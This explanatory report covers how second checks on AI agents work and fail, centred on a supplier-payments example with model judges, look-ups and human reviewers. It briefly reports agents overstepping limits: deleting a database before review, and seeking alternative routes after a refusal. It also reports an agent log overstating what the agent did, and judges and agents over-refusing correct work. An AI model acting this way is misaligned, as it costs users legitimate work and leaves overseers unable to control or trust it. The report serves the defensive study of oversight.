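Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that a model reviewing code without a written specification can only compare the code with itself, so it can flag code that looks odd but can't determine what the code was supposed to do. He proposes an executable specification, a requirement written so that software can test it. For the Canadian invoice, it might read: "Given a supplier in Canada, when the invoice shows a dollar sign and no currency, then hold the payment." A program can check this every time, regardless of how the agent or the judge interprets dollar signs.

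Zietsman tried the idea in three small experiments, each with five short programs that contained one planted error apiece. Claude found all the textbook errors, such as a loop that stopped one step too early, without any specification. It had more trouble when the code broke a convention of some profession. In the third experiment, four coding assistants each reviewed five such programs five times:

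| What the program got wrong | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the gas-trading day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Which diagnosis code may come first | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Check on a ship's identification number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity charges | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

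The tests caught all five errors. In the fuel program, Zietsman had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude's reviews all gave the swapped values as the official ones, so a second Claude reviewer would have agreed with the first. A different model would have helped here, because Gemini had the rule right, but none of the models would have helped with the diagnosis codes.

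The tests' perfect score means very little, because Zietsman wrote them to detect errors that were already known. In real work, people don't write tests for cases they haven't thought of. The reviewers' scores are more informative, since they show how much a reviewer's success depends on whether its training covered the convention. If it didn't, a sentence of documentation can supply the convention. In the second experiment, Zietsman had to remove the code comments and start again after discovering that they stated the right convention, which gave the reviewer something to check against.

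But a written requirement doesn't make a model judge reliable. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a plain-English description, a correct program and a faulty one. The models often rejected the correct program. On one set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26% of the correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, and 36% when also asked to explain its answer and propose a fix. For GPT-4o, an older model, the same change on another set raised the number of correct programs rejected from 184 to 451, while the number of faulty programs approved fell from 19 to almost none. The change therefore added roughly 14 false alarms for each extra error caught.

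In about half of the explanations for these false rejections, the judge claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without an example to prove it. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the judge's corrected version against tests, which can confirm or refute the judge's objection. Newer models may reject correct work less often, but asking a judge to find and fix faults will probably still change how readily it objects, so a team should measure false alarms with the exact instructions it plans to use.

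#### When the specification is wrong

An error in the specification passes through every check that relies on the specification. If the company's written policy says to pay Canadian suppliers in US dollars, the agent will follow the policy, the judge will confirm that it did, and a test based on the policy will pass. Zietsman acknowledges this limit and says that finding such errors requires contact with users and observing what happens after release.

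The same thing can happen on a smaller scale when the agent writes its own tests. If an agent mistakenly treats invoice amounts as excluding tax, it will write a test that adds tax to them. Zietsman cites a 2025 study in which tests written by models concentrated on the kinds of errors models make and neglected many that people make. A test is therefore a separate check only if its expected results come from a source other than the agent, such as last year's audited payments.

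The argument for specifications therefore holds for errors in carrying out a requirement and for mistakes that contradict one, but not for errors in the requirement itself, because the maker and the checker also share the specification.

### Several judges reading one invoice

The clearest evidence that shared documents matter more than shared models comes from a study of payment checks. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) built twelve judges by pairing each of four small open models with each of three sources: the invoice email, the supplier's entry in the company's accounting system, and the supplier's own web portal. Each source alone was enough to check a payment, and in some tests one source contained false information.

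In the main study, whose hypotheses Zanolini fixed before collecting the data, the judges that approved a wrong payment had read the false source in 99.9% of 3,120 cases. Whether two judges had read the same source was a good predictor of whether they would wrongly approve the same payments (a rank correlation of 0.77), but whether they ran on the same model was not (−0.21).

Larger models followed the same pattern. In a smaller set of tests with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, all 2,040 verdicts were right except when the judge's own source contained false details, and then they were always wrong. Although the two models come from different companies, they made the same error every time they read the same false invoice. They had checked the payment correctly against the invoice, and the two did match.

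This is why confirming a bank detail from a separate source can catch more errors than adding another judge. Suppose 10 of 1,000 invoices carry a wrong account number, and the agent copies every number faithfully. A judge that compares payments with invoices approves all 10 wrong payments, and so do five such judges. A rule layer that compares payments with the supplier register blocks all 10, as long as the register doesn't contain the same wrong numbers. If 5% of the register's entries are out of date, the rule layer also holds about 50 of the 990 correct payments until somebody confirms the new details. These false alarms are the main drawback of the check, and a phone call can settle them.

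The benefit disappears if the two sources aren't separate. If staff update the register by copying account numbers from incoming invoices, a wrong number on an invoice will soon be in the register too. Calling the phone number printed on the invoice has the same weakness. More generally, Zanolini counts sources fed by the same upstream data as one.

#### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini also compared ways of combining the twelve verdicts. One rule approved a payment if the judges in favour had read at least two different sources between them. The alternative was a weighted vote, with weights chosen on earlier data. The source rule and the best voting rule each let through about 0.1% of wrong payments, but the source rule blocked 0.9% of correct ones and the voting rule blocked 7.4%. A simple majority blocked 57% of correct payments. These false-alarm rates are higher than a company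 would normally see, because many of the tests were deliberate attempts to make the judges refuse correct payments.

The agent's written explanation of the payment, which all twelve judges read, led to most of the wrongful refusals. When Zanolini hid the explanation from the judges, refusals fell to within 5 percentage points of their usual level. A judge that needs only the request, the payment and a source document probably shouldn't see the explanation.

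The source rule failed one of its main tests. Under one set of conditions, the only two judges that still approved a correct payment had both read the invoice. Their verdicts would have been the same if the invoice had been false, so no way of combining the twelve verdicts could have been right in both situations. Adding a rule layer that compared the payment with the accounting record solved this in all the conditions tested, because a fixed program can't be persuaded. With this layer in place, the source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments and the best voting rule blocked 5.8%.

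The payments were invented and the three sources were independent by design, so the percentages won't apply to a real accounts department. Zanolini also concedes that this task hardly needs language models. If all three sources were structured records, three simple programs could do the checking. Models are needed when the evidence is an email or a contract, or when the action is a message with no fields to compare.

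A check against these records can also miss a second payment of the same invoice. The duplicate has the right supplier, account and amount, so it matches all three sources. To catch it, the check needs another source, such as the list of payments already made.

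## When the second check is a person

A person can check a payment against information that no model judge has seen. An accounts clerk may remember that a supplier changed banks in March, or can phone the supplier to ask. But a clerk who only reads the agent's summary and clicks "approve" has used no more information than a second model would. Much of the evidence on how people check each other comes from hospitals, where two nurses often verify a drug before one of them gives it.

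### Nurses checking nurses

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital and recorded how each double check happened. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then looked for errors by comparing the observations with the patients' records.

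Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of these doses (1.0%) got an independent check. Another 92.5% got a primed check, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as the dose she has just worked out. Where the policy applied, double checks made no clear difference to errors. The odds ratio was 0.89, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.21. (An odds ratio below 1 means fewer errors with a double check.)

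For the other 1,577 doses, the second check was optional. Nurses chose to do one for 416 of them, and errors were less likely for those doses (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check has a real doubt and wants an answer. But the nurses picked which doses to check, so those doses may have differed in other ways.

The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works. It is better evidence about what happens when a hospital requires two signatures. The checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

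*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. The table shows the four most informative comparisons.

| Study | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on geriatric wards, 129,234 doses | 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with a single check, 2.12 with a double check | Relied partly on voluntary incident reports |
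| Trial of insulin injections, 5,238 doses | Odds ratio 0.85 after allowing for differences between nurses (interval 0.59 to 1.21) | Nurses reported their own errors in one group only |
| Simulation with 43 pairs of nurses | Wrong drug caught by 54% with a single check and 100% with a double check; wrong dose caught by 9% and 33% | The two groups gave different drugs |
| Observation in a Finnish hospital, 1,058 doses | Odds ratio 0.44 (interval 0.27 to 0.72) | Not a randomised comparison |

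If the geriatric figures are right and the second check was the only difference, the second nurse missed about 71% of the errors that the first had missed (2.12 / 2.98). Such a check still prevents some harm, but it is much weaker than the multiplication argument implies. In the simulation, two-thirds of the double-checking group also missed the wrong dose.

Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was little compelling evidence for double checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation, objected in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019). It pointed out that the two good-quality studies that measured errors both described their double checks as independent and found fewer errors with them. It also noted that none of the 13 studies reviewed compared independent checks with primed ones.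 The case for independence therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and two favourable studies.

Nurses also tend to skip the parts of a check that require the most thought. In one study that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of opioid dosing, participants completed a median of one of seven double-check items.

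### People reviewing agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%), even though the researchers had warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

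Few of the failures came from doing nothing. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects by different routes.)

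The largest loss came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code failed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 unresolved tasks. More experienced programmers did better, but those who rated themselves advanced fixed only 57% of the defects. The tasks were short and the researchers had planted the defects, so these rates may not hold for professional reviewers working on their own code.

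Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied approval of actions instead of finished work. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Yan compared three arrangements:

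| Arrangement | Requests per person | Overreaching actions approved when the person was asked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model clears some actions and refers the rest | 10.0 | 46% |
| The person sets standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

In the second arrangement, the model referred all seven overreaching actions, but people approved nearly half of them. A team needs this figure, the reviewer's miss rate, when it scores a judge's referrals, and it is well above the 20% in the earlier example. The 67% isn't directly comparable with the other figures, because people who had set a rule of "never" didn't receive the request.

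Some of these approvals may not have been errors from the user's point of view. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is harmless and arguably helpful. That explanation is less plausible for the 35% of people in the first group who approved the permanent deletion. But nothing real was at stake, and participants spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

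There is less field data. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. The rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. The decline is consistent with reviewers having less time for each change, but it doesn't prove that they miss more errors, since good code needs fewer comments.

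### Why an approval depends on the proposal

One reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A nurse who has already heard "5 milligrams" judges whether 5 sounds right instead of working out the dose. Familiarity makes this worse. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a nurse explained why she didn't repeat the full check: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A clerk could easily reason the same way about the thirteenth monthly payment to a supplier, even though the supplier's account number has just changed.

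An agent's explanation can have a similar effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an agent that browses the web. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. A reasonable process can still produce a wrong answer, for example if the agent visits the right museum's website but reads the price for the wrong year.

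People also monitor an automated system less closely when it has been reliable, which adds to the problem. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a more accurate agent will make its human checker less alert, and a miss rate measured while the agent is making many errors will underestimate how often the checker misses errors when they are rare.

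Two checkers can also each rely on the other, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The first nurse calculates less carefully because a colleague will check, and the colleague checks less carefully because the first nurse is competent. Seniority can weaken the check further. In the simulation trial, some junior nurses suspected an error, but a more experienced colleague talked them out of acting on it. A person reviewing an agent's work can rely on tests as the nurses rely on each other. One participant in the coding study reported assuming the solution was correct once the tests passed. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people verified more when they felt accountable for the decision, which is a reason to make one named person accountable for each approval.

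Finally, people get tired of being asked. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users, and only three said they read approval requests carefully. Thirteen used the "Always Allow" button just to stop the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some users did to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that the user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that such a record may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so software that learns permissions from past approvals may learn the wrong permissions.

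It is still unclear how much each mechanism contributes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and fatigue among reviewers of AI-written code as topics that need controlled experiments and field studies.

### Do people and models miss the same errors?

A person who misses many of an agent's errors can still be a useful second check if the model judge catches most of the ones the person misses. None of the studies of human reviewers described above measured how often a person and a model judge miss the same agent error, so there is no φ for that pairing to compare with the 0.43 for Yang's two judges.

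The closest evidence comes from code review. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,800 past software changes, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had found some of the bugs before the change went into the shared code, and people discovered the others only afterwards. The researchers then asked model reviewers to examine the original changes and counted a bug as caught if it appeared in the model's top five comments.

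On the public projects, the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found in time and 64.2% of those found later. It caught many bugs that the original review had missed, which is a good reason to use both people and models as reviewers. But it missed a larger share of the bugs found later, so some bugs are probably hard for both. The two groups can't be used to calculate φ, because the researchers collected them in different ways and had no record of how carefully anyone had reviewed each change. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

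There are also anecdotes of people and models looking in different places. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One AI reviewer reported a serious fault in raw code, and an expert remarked that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened that code. The difference in this case came from effort, so a human reviewer with the time and a reason to open the code might have found the same fault.

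Giving a person the model's review doesn't necessarily combine the strengths of both. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers worked with model-written reviews. The reviews increased the number of minor issues the developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and didn't save them any time. The reviews had redirected the developers' attention to what the model had noticed.

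### How to present a case to a reviewer

The mechanisms suggest several changes to the way a reviewer works, but the evidence for them is uneven.

The reviewer should form a judgement before seeing the agent's. For a payment, the clerk could read the invoice and the supplier register, then type in the payee, account and amount. The software would then show the agent's version and flag any difference. This matches ISMP's definition of an independent check, in which neither person knows the other's result. The two good hospital studies support this approach indirectly. Dissanayake and colleagues also cite experiments with "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before or while they receive an AI's advice and can reduce overreliance. Those experiments concerned advice, and none of the agent studies described above tested a reviewer who had to judge first.

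The reviewer also needs source evidence, because an agent's summary can be wrong about what the agent did. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions, the agent's log listed three items added to an online pizza order. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser contained only two of them. For a payment, the source evidence would be the invoice, the register entry and the prepared payment, shown side by side without the agent's explanation.

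Better displays have had disappointing results so far. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Such a small study could have missed a modest improvement, but a team shouldn't assume that a clearer display will help reviewers catch more errors.

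*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed approval designs and found that most requests in commercial products show only the command on a single line, which gives the reviewer very little to judge. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model, recommends putting the software's own warning above the agent's description, since a model can attach a reassuring explanation to a dangerous command.

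One reason to limit the number of reviews is the time they take. At 6.4 minutes each, the average for the nurses' checks, reviewing 500 payments a day would take 53 hours, or about seven full-time clerks. ISMP recommends considering barriers such as barcode scanning first, and using a few independent checks at the most dangerous points. But fewer requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Yan's participants approved no fewer overreaching actions when a model cut their requests from 18 to 10. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so the study doesn't show whether a lighter load helps someone who reviews agents all day, every day.

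The action has to wait until the review is complete, because an agent can delete a database before anyone has time to read the command, as happened at PocketOS. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* says that software should never answer an approval request automatically, and that stopping the agent should cancel any open requests so that a late click can't approve an old action. It reports tests of both rules, but these cover software behaviour and don't show that people make better decisions. A refusal also has to cover every route to the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for alternative paths after a refusal, so an agent that can't pay through one system may try another.

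Giving reviewers feedback on their own misses might be the most promising change. In the coding study, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Their checks were better aimed at the requirements, though no more frequent. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could account for some or all of the improvement.

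### Should model reviewers replace people?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review of code unnecessary. He claims that agents can do everything review is for, including finding defects, enforcing style and sharing knowledge, and can do it faster and more cheaply. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and changes often wait a day or more. He also claims that letting agents write code while requiring people to approve it is a dead end. The volume overwhelms the reviewers, who approve code because it looks right and the tests pass.

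The second claim fits the evidence well. Participants in the coding study missed most silent defects but were still confident, and Yan's participants approved many actions they should have questioned. A company whose main protection is a quick human approval is probably much less protected than it thinks.

The first claim is weaker. Monperrus presents no new experiment. His main evidence that agents are capable is that they can resolve over 80% of the problems in SWE-bench, but somebody has already found and described those problems. A reviewer has to find faults that nobody has reported. On that task, the best model in Yang and colleagues' benchmark missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Models are improving quickly, though. The best overall score on the public projects rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026.

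Performance was up to 25.5% worse on one large company's private code. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that a reviewer can recognise only with more knowledge of the project. Monperrus himself would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code and changes that depend on requirements no agent has received. The last of these exceptions could cover a lot of the work in a company where much of the knowledge is not written down.

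He acknowledges that a model may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make. His remedy for missed defects in general is to have several agents review each change and require them to agree. This helps less than it appears to, since the second of Yang's two judges was worth only about a third of an independent check. In one of Zietsman's experiments, a program used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. All five model reviews criticised an assumption about sorting but declared the program correct.

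Monperrus would also call in a person when the agents report uncertainty or when a change crosses a risk threshold. Reported uncertainty is an unreliable trigger for code, because Kaddour and colleagues found that a reviewing model's confidence barely distinguished working solutions from failed ones. The risk threshold is safer if a fixed rule sets it, such as requiring a person to review every payment to a new account and every command that deletes live data.

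## Designing and testing a second check: a payments example

In this invented example, a company's agent prepares 10,000 supplier payments a month and gets 1% of them wrong. The company adds a model judge, which reads each invoice and the prepared payment. The judge missed 10% of the planted errors in a general test, so the company expects 10 of the 100 wrong payments to go out. But the judge misses 50% of the agent's own errors, because many of them look fine on the invoice, so 50 wrong payments go out.

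The company then adds a look-up, a short program that compares each payment with the supplier records. It misses 30% of the 50 errors that got past the judge, which leaves 15. The company has to measure that 30% on those 50 errors, not on all 100.

Both checks also hold correct payments. Suppose the judge holds 2% of the 9,900 correct ones and the look-up holds a different 1%. A clerk spends six minutes on each held payment and releases 20% of the bad ones.

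| Per month | Judge alone | Judge and look-up |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments that no check holds | 50 | 15 |
| Wrong payments held | 50 | 85 |
| Correct payments held | 198 | 297 |
| Clerk's time | 24.8 hours | 38.2 hours |
| Wrong payments the clerk releases | 10 | 17 |
| Wrong payments that go out | 60 | 32 |

The look-up stops 28 more wrong payments for 13.4 more hours of the clerk's time, or about 29 minutes each. That time is well spent if a wrong payment usually takes longer than that to put right. With both checks in place, the clerk had a chance to stop more than half of the wrong payments that still go out, so better evidence for the clerk might now help more than a third check.

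In practice, too, a check can miss real errors more often than planted ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The two miss rates aren't directly comparable because the sets contain different kinds of error, and with only 52 real cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

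The look-up should run separately and be able to hold a payment by itself. If its result goes to the judge instead, the judge may stop reading the documents. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges whether an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. For 24 of the standards, the researchers removed the replacement from the official record, so the record listed the old standard as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors when it had only the two documents' titles, dates and summaries, but only one when it also had the faulty record. The other three judges also caught fewer errors when they had the faulty record. In the same way, a judge that sees "account matches register" may ignore a letter in the file saying that the supplier has changed banks.

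### The same average, but very different months

The calculation so far has used averages, which don't show whether errors are spread across batches or concentrated in a few. If a batch has 1,000 payments and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 10 will be wrong, with a standard deviation of about 3, and about one batch in 300 will have 20 or more errors. If instead each batch has a 1% chance of a single fault that makes every payment wrong, the average is still 10, but 99 batches in 100 have no errors and the other has 1,000.

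Most real cases lie in between. If n is the number of payments, p the error rate and ρ the correlation between the errors on any two payments, then:

variance of the number wrong = np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Average number wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 1 (one shared fault) | 10 | 99.5 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small test, more than triples the spread.

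A good record is weak evidence against a shared fault. If the company runs ten batches a month and each has a separate 1% chance of the fault, it has a 30% chance of going a year without a wrong payment (0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30). The judge's 50% miss rate is also an average, and its misses can be concentrated in one type of invoice. If it misses every Canadian invoice and catches everything else, as it may, its miss rate will be much higher than 50% in a month with many Canadian invoices.

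Splitting the work among ten agents doesn't help if they all run on the same model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical monograph, shows that a fault in a shared model reaches every agent at once, so it doesn't average out as the number of agents grows. Insurers call this accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) separates single points of failure from correlated losses, where one outside event causes losses in many separate deployments. For the payments company, a faulty model update would be a single point of failure. A change in the standard invoice format could cause agents from several developers to make errors in the same week, and using different models might not prevent that.

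### Limiting the damage from a repeated error

The damage from a repeated error depends on how fast it produces wrong payments and how long it runs:

wrong payments = (affected payments per day) × (days until someone stops it)

The company makes about 500 payments per working day. If a fault makes 5% of them wrong and suppliers start to complain after ten working days, 250 wrong payments will have gone out by then. Each of the four safeguards below reduces one of these numbers or the money at stake in each payment.

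**Small first batches.** After any change to the agent, the company can release a few payments, compare them with known correct answers, and only then release the rest. A fault that affects every payment will show up in the first one. A fault that affects 5% of payments has a 64% chance of showing up in a random batch of 20 and a 95% chance in a batch of 60. Choosing at least one payment of each kind (foreign currency, new supplier, credit note) finds such faults with fewer payments.

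**Spending caps.** *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026, working draft) lists caps on the value, number and speed of transactions among the controls for an agent's tools. One overall cap does little here because it has to allow a normal day's payments. If payments average $2,000, that is $1 million a day, and a fault that misdirects ordinary payments never exceeds it. A cap of $20,000 a day on payments to accounts the company hasn't paid before is much tighter. The payment software should enforce this cap.

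**Delayed settlement.** Hsu and colleagues class moving funds as irreversible but a trade inside a cancellation window as partly reversible. Holding payments for two days before the bank sends them makes them partly reversible too, as long as the company looks for errors during those two days. If it learns of errors only from suppliers who haven't been paid, the delay just postpones their complaints.

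The company can stop the agent when the same error recurs, but a few repeats will happen by chance. Suppose the agent makes an average of five wrong payments a day, and these fall at random into 20 equally common kinds. Some kind will occur at least twice on about two days in five, at least three times on one day in 24, and at least four times on less than one day in 300. A second occurrence is therefore a good reason to hold payments of that kind while someone investigates, and a third is a good reason to stop the agent. To do this, the company has to record the kind of each error, because a daily total of five looks normal even if all five are the same.

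Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a simpler rule. It goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. If false alarms were independent, a 0.4% rate would produce three in a row about once in 16 million attempts. But a judge that wrongly blocks an action may well block the next attempt for the same reason, so the rule also stops the agent when the judge keeps repeating an error. The rule counts only blocks, so an error that the judge approves every time won't trigger it. To catch such errors, the company needs reports from the look-up, the clerk, the suppliers and a regular audit.

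### Repeated errors are easier to fix

A repeatable error makes it easier to test a fix and find past mistakes. Suppose the agent pays a Canadian invoice in US dollars in ten runs out of ten. The company adds an instruction to hold any invoice that doesn't state its currency, then runs the agent ten more times in a copy of the payment system. If the agent holds the invoice every time, that is strong evidence that the fix works on this invoice. The company can also search its records for earlier payments with the same error and recover the overpayments.

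A variable error is much harder to test. If the agent picks the wrong supplier in one run out of twenty, there is a 60% chance of ten clean runs even without a fix. The company would need about 60 clean runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

The company should then keep the Canadian invoice as a test and run it after every change, along with several variations and some similar invoices that the agent should still pay. The similar invoices matter because an instruction to stop can make an agent stop too often, as it did with GPT-6 Astra in the quality-control experiment.

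### Testing the check with the agent's own errors

The ideal test set would contain only errors the agent really made, but these take a long time to collect. At a 1% error rate, someone has to audit about 10,000 payments to find 100 errors. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a study of models that review an agent's actions before they run, had only 31 usable pairs of natural errors. Reviewing three steps together instead of one raised the catch rate by 9.7 percentage points, but the interval ran from -3.2 to +25.8 points, so the result was inconclusive.

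A practical compromise is to collect the real failures available and plant the same errors in other payments:

1. Collect wrong payments from audits, supplier complaints and test runs, including ones that the judge approved.
2. Identify what went wrong in each, and plant the same error in ordinary past payments.
3. Show each check the planted version and the untouched version separately.
4. Count a catch only if the check flags the planted version, for the right reason, and passes the untouched one.
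5. Record every check's verdict on every case, and count the cases that all of them missed.

The comparison in steps 3 and 4 prevents a judge from scoring well by objecting to everything. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, used this method with 60 one-digit errors and 60 conceptual ones, such as a wrongly stated formula. Its fixed programs caught none of the conceptual errors, and its four model judges labelled at most about a third of them as errors. The company would therefore learn little about mistakes in the agent's plan from a test set of mostly wrong digits.

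The test needs separate cases for missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared correct clinical notes with versions containing one planted error. When the error added or altered something, LLM judges scored the faulty note below the correct one 79–94% of the time. When it removed a fact, they did so only 50–63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. An agent that ignores a credit note and pays the full invoice makes this kind of error. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts and then checked each one separately.

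The company should leave out planted errors that make no difference, such as swapping two lines of an invoice without changing the total. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), excluding two types of fault that the automatic tests were right to ignore raised the tests' catch rate from 47.7% to 58.3%. A model judge in the same study caught 87.1% of all the faulty optimization models but also rejected 53.3% of the correct ones. If the company's judge held correct payments at that rate, the clerk would need about 530 hours a month to review them.

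Planted errors are still usually more clear-cut than real ones. In the study by Fox and colleagues, the same judge scored 0.939 on errors the researchers constructed and 0.827 on errors physicians selected. When they moved two methods from test notes to real ones, false alarms rose from 2.7% to 22.4% for one and from 6.2% to 44.2% for the other. The two higher figures are upper limits, because some notes counted as correct probably had real omissions. The company should therefore measure false alarms on a sample of live payments and have someone look at each alarm before calling it false.

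The clerk needs testing too. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally putting a wrong proposal in the reviewer's queue and having software block it if the reviewer approves it. This measures the clerk's miss rate under normal working conditions. They also say such tests need safeguards so that the results aren't used to punish staff.

### What zero joint misses means

Suppose the judge and the look-up together catch every error in a test. The true joint miss rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no joint misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set that chance to 5%:

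(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If there are no joint misses in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

| Cases with no joint miss | Joint miss rate could still be | Wrong payments past both checks, out of 100 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | up to 10 |
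| 300 | 1% | up to 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 0.1 |

The approximation is poor for very small tests. For five cases it gives 60%, while the exact formula gives 45%.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, which planted errors often aren't. If the company makes 300 test cases by changing the amounts on ten real failures, a check that catches one version of a failure will probably catch the other 29. The test is then closer to ten cases than to 300, and the joint miss rate could still be around 26%. Adding different kinds of failure improves the test more than adding copies. However many cases the set has, the test can't measure how often the checks miss kinds of error that aren't in it.

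### When to measure again

The company should repeat the test whenever the model, instructions, tools or rules change for the agent or any of the checks. It should also repeat the test when the payments change, such as when it first pays a group of suppliers in a new country. Hsu and colleagues propose listing in advance the changes that cancel an earlier test result. In their example of an agent that handles payment problems at a bank, a new model version suspends the agent's approval until the bank has retested the agent. In two other examples, the approval lasts a month at most, even if nothing changes. Repeating the test regularly is sensible because, as Yang found, a provider may switch models without telling the customer.

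Fixing the agent changes the judge's miss rate. Suppose 40 of the agent's 100 monthly errors were Canadian invoices, and the judge missed all of them along with 10 of the other 60. Once the company fixes the Canadian problem, the judge's miss rate falls from 50% to 17% without any change to the judge. The miss rate can also rise if the company fixes errors that the judge was good at catching.

### What separating duties among agents costs

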